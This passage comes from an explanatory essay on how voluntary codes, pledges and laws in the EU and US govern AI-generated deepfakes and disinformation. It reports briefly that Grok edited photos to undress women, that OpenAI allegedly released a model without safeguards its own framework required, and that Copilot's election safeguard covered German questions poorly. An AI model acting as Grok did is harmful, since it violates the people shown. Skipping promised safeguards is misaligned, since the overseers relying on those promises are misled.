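Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first signatories of the European Union's code of practice on disinformation in 2018. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. A stricter version in 2022 added detailed commitments and regular reports in a common format, but it required little on synthetic media. Signatories that spread AI-generated content promised to take into account the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft.

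Twitter left the code in May 2023. That September TrustLab, a company measuring disinformation for the code's signatories, published a comparison of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Disinformation was easiest to find on Twitter, the only one of the six outside the code. But Elon Musk had bought Twitter seven months before it left and cut its moderation staff. His policies probably explain both the departure and the disinformation.

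Platforms that stayed in the code also had serious failures. AI Forensics, itself a signatory, described several in *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, its report for April to July 2024. Meta's systems caught less than 5% of undeclared political advertisements. One pro-Russian campaign reached more than 38 million users in France and Germany, and Meta did not identify most of the campaign's advertisements as political in time. A platform can hardly enforce an AI disclosure rule for political advertisements if it does not identify them as political.

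AI Forensics also tested whether chatbots blocked questions about elections, as some companies had set them to do because the answers could be wrong. Microsoft's Copilot blocked 90% of questions about the EU elections in English but only 28% in German. Microsoft could truthfully have reported that it had a safeguard, even though Copilot did not block most of the German questions. AI Forensics urged the EU to make its voluntary codes on elections binding, with penalties.

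On July 1, 2025, the EU's disinformation code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Joining remains voluntary, but the largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit, which now covers any commitments they have made under the code. Breaking a commitment is not automatically illegal. But the DSA separately requires these platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue if they do not.

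Several platforms dropped some of their commitments shortly before the change. Google, for example, refused to add fact-checks to its search results and YouTube. Fact-checking had just lost political support in the United States, so the coming audits may not have been the reason. But such audits give a company a reason to promise less, because the auditor checks only what the company promised.

The DSA still applies to platforms that leave the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because its paid check marks misled users about which accounts were genuine.

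### Marking as a legal duty

The AI Act, unlike the disinformation code, makes the central promise compulsory. Article 50 requires companies to mark the output of their generators in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to give generators already on the market more time.

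The Commission also brought in experts to write a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The first draft, published in December 2025, recommended combining provenance data with an invisible watermark. A company that declines to sign still has to obey the Act, and must show in some other way that its marking is adequate. The code therefore has a more modest purpose than the White House commitments had, since the law already requires companies to mark content and the code only explains how.

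A legal duty does not guarantee compliance. Indicator looked for the detection tools that California now requires and found that some companies did not have one. Some of these companies may have needed more time or believed that the law did not cover them. A check a year later would be a fairer test.

### Holding companies to their own frameworks

Another California law, SB 53, enforces promises that companies write for themselves. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

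SB 53 also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and explain its reasons. This makes it riskier to leave an important change off a list of revisions, as Steven Adler accused OpenAI of doing in 2025, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from replacing its promise to pause.

A developer accused of breaking its own framework can still argue that the wording is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A legal penalty gives developers a new reason to word their frameworks loosely.

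SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as the deaths of more than 50 people, so it barely applies to deceptive media. But a legislature could write a similar law for companies' published policies on election deepfakes.

### From a pledge on sexual deepfakes to the Take It Down Act

In May 2025, eight months after several AI companies made their promise to the White House about sexual images, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

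The pledge probably did not lead to the law, because senators had introduced the bill in June 2024, three months before the companies made their promise. It did not prevent the law either. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, so this case does not support the view that voluntary pledges always delay legislation. Unlike political deepfakes, sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims and almost no public defenders.

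The law and the pledge also cover different parties. The companies promised to change how they build and test models, while the law applies to people who publish the images and platforms that host them. The law does not require makers of image generators to test them.

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok edited photographs on X to undress women. Platforms' legal duty to remove such images did not begin until May 2026, and even now a fake picture of a woman in a bikini may fall outside the law's definition, which covers nudity and sexual conduct. The law also deals with images only after someone has published them. If xAI had made and kept the companies' promise, it might have prevented many of the worst images.

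### When a broken promise is deception

A company that breaks a public promise may violate American consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, without proving that the business intended to deceive anyone.

The FTC has applied this to an industry code. Google had said it followed the Network Advertising Initiative's code, which required members to disclose how they collected data. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with the code, and of telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them when it did. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC could fine Google because the company was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. The FTC usually can't fine a company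 for a first deceptive statement of this kind.

Consumers have also sued over statements other than ordinary advertisements. In the 1990s Nike answered reports of abuses in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters defending its labor practices. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that the statements were false. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether its statements were true.

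Under these principles, a company would run the greatest legal risk by falsely telling customers "we mark every image our tool makes", because that is a factual claim about a current product and a tester could disprove it in minutes. A promise to be "seeking to detect" deceptive content is much safer, because the FTC would have to show that the company was not even trying. A promise about the future is also harder to attack, since a company may sincerely intend to keep it and later change its mind.

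The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. It could show this more easily for a business that bought a tool because it marked its images than for a user who had never heard of the Munich accord. No American regulator seems to have penalized a company for breaking the accord or the White House commitments.

Consumer law offers little help against campaigns. It regulates trade, and a candidate who promises not to use deepfakes is not selling anything.

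### Laws against political deepfakes

In 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) declined to write the rule on deepfakes that Public Citizen had requested, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. The FEC said only that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies "irrespective of the technology used". That ban covers candidates and their agents but not outside groups. The Republican National Committee argued that the ban forbids only pretending to speak for another candidate, so it would not cover a fake picture of a rival.

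State laws are more specific, but Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported for the Associated Press that they had not stopped campaigns from running AI advertisements without disclosure. In New York, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, ran a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. New York requires such videos to disclose their use of AI, but this one disclosed only, in small text, that Blakeman's campaign had paid for it. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Goldin's article appeared in late September, less than six weeks before the election.

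A disclosure law therefore has the same weakness as a pledge if nobody enforces it before the vote. But Wesleyan's figures on disclaimers don't show whether such laws have an effect, because they combine states with and without them. Researchers could compare the two groups of states before and after each law took effect. Selection bias would be less of a problem than with pledges, because a campaign can't choose whether its state's law applies to it.

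Courts have limited how far these laws can go. In 2024 California banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates around elections and required prominent labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also struck down a companion law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes, but because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on free-speech grounds.

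Some legislators are still trying to write a narrower ban. In Utah, *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026) proposes making it a misdemeanor to distribute certain deepfakes in the 45 days before an election. The ban would cover only media that is realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, made without the consent of someone shown in it, and intended to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Obvious parody would probably be allowed. Courts might still object, because judges are wary of letting officials decide which political speech is false.

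Private pledges have an advantage over laws because the First Amendment restricts governments, not what candidates promise each other. Brown and Warren's agreement kept outside groups off the air, which Congress could not have done by law. Two candidates could also agree to pay a penalty for every deepfake of the other, even in a state where a court has struck down a ban. Sitaraman suggests that governments could encourage such agreements by linking them to public campaign funding. Candidates who now gain little from signing would then have a financial reason to sign, though a court might ask whether the state was buying a restriction on speech that it could not impose directly.
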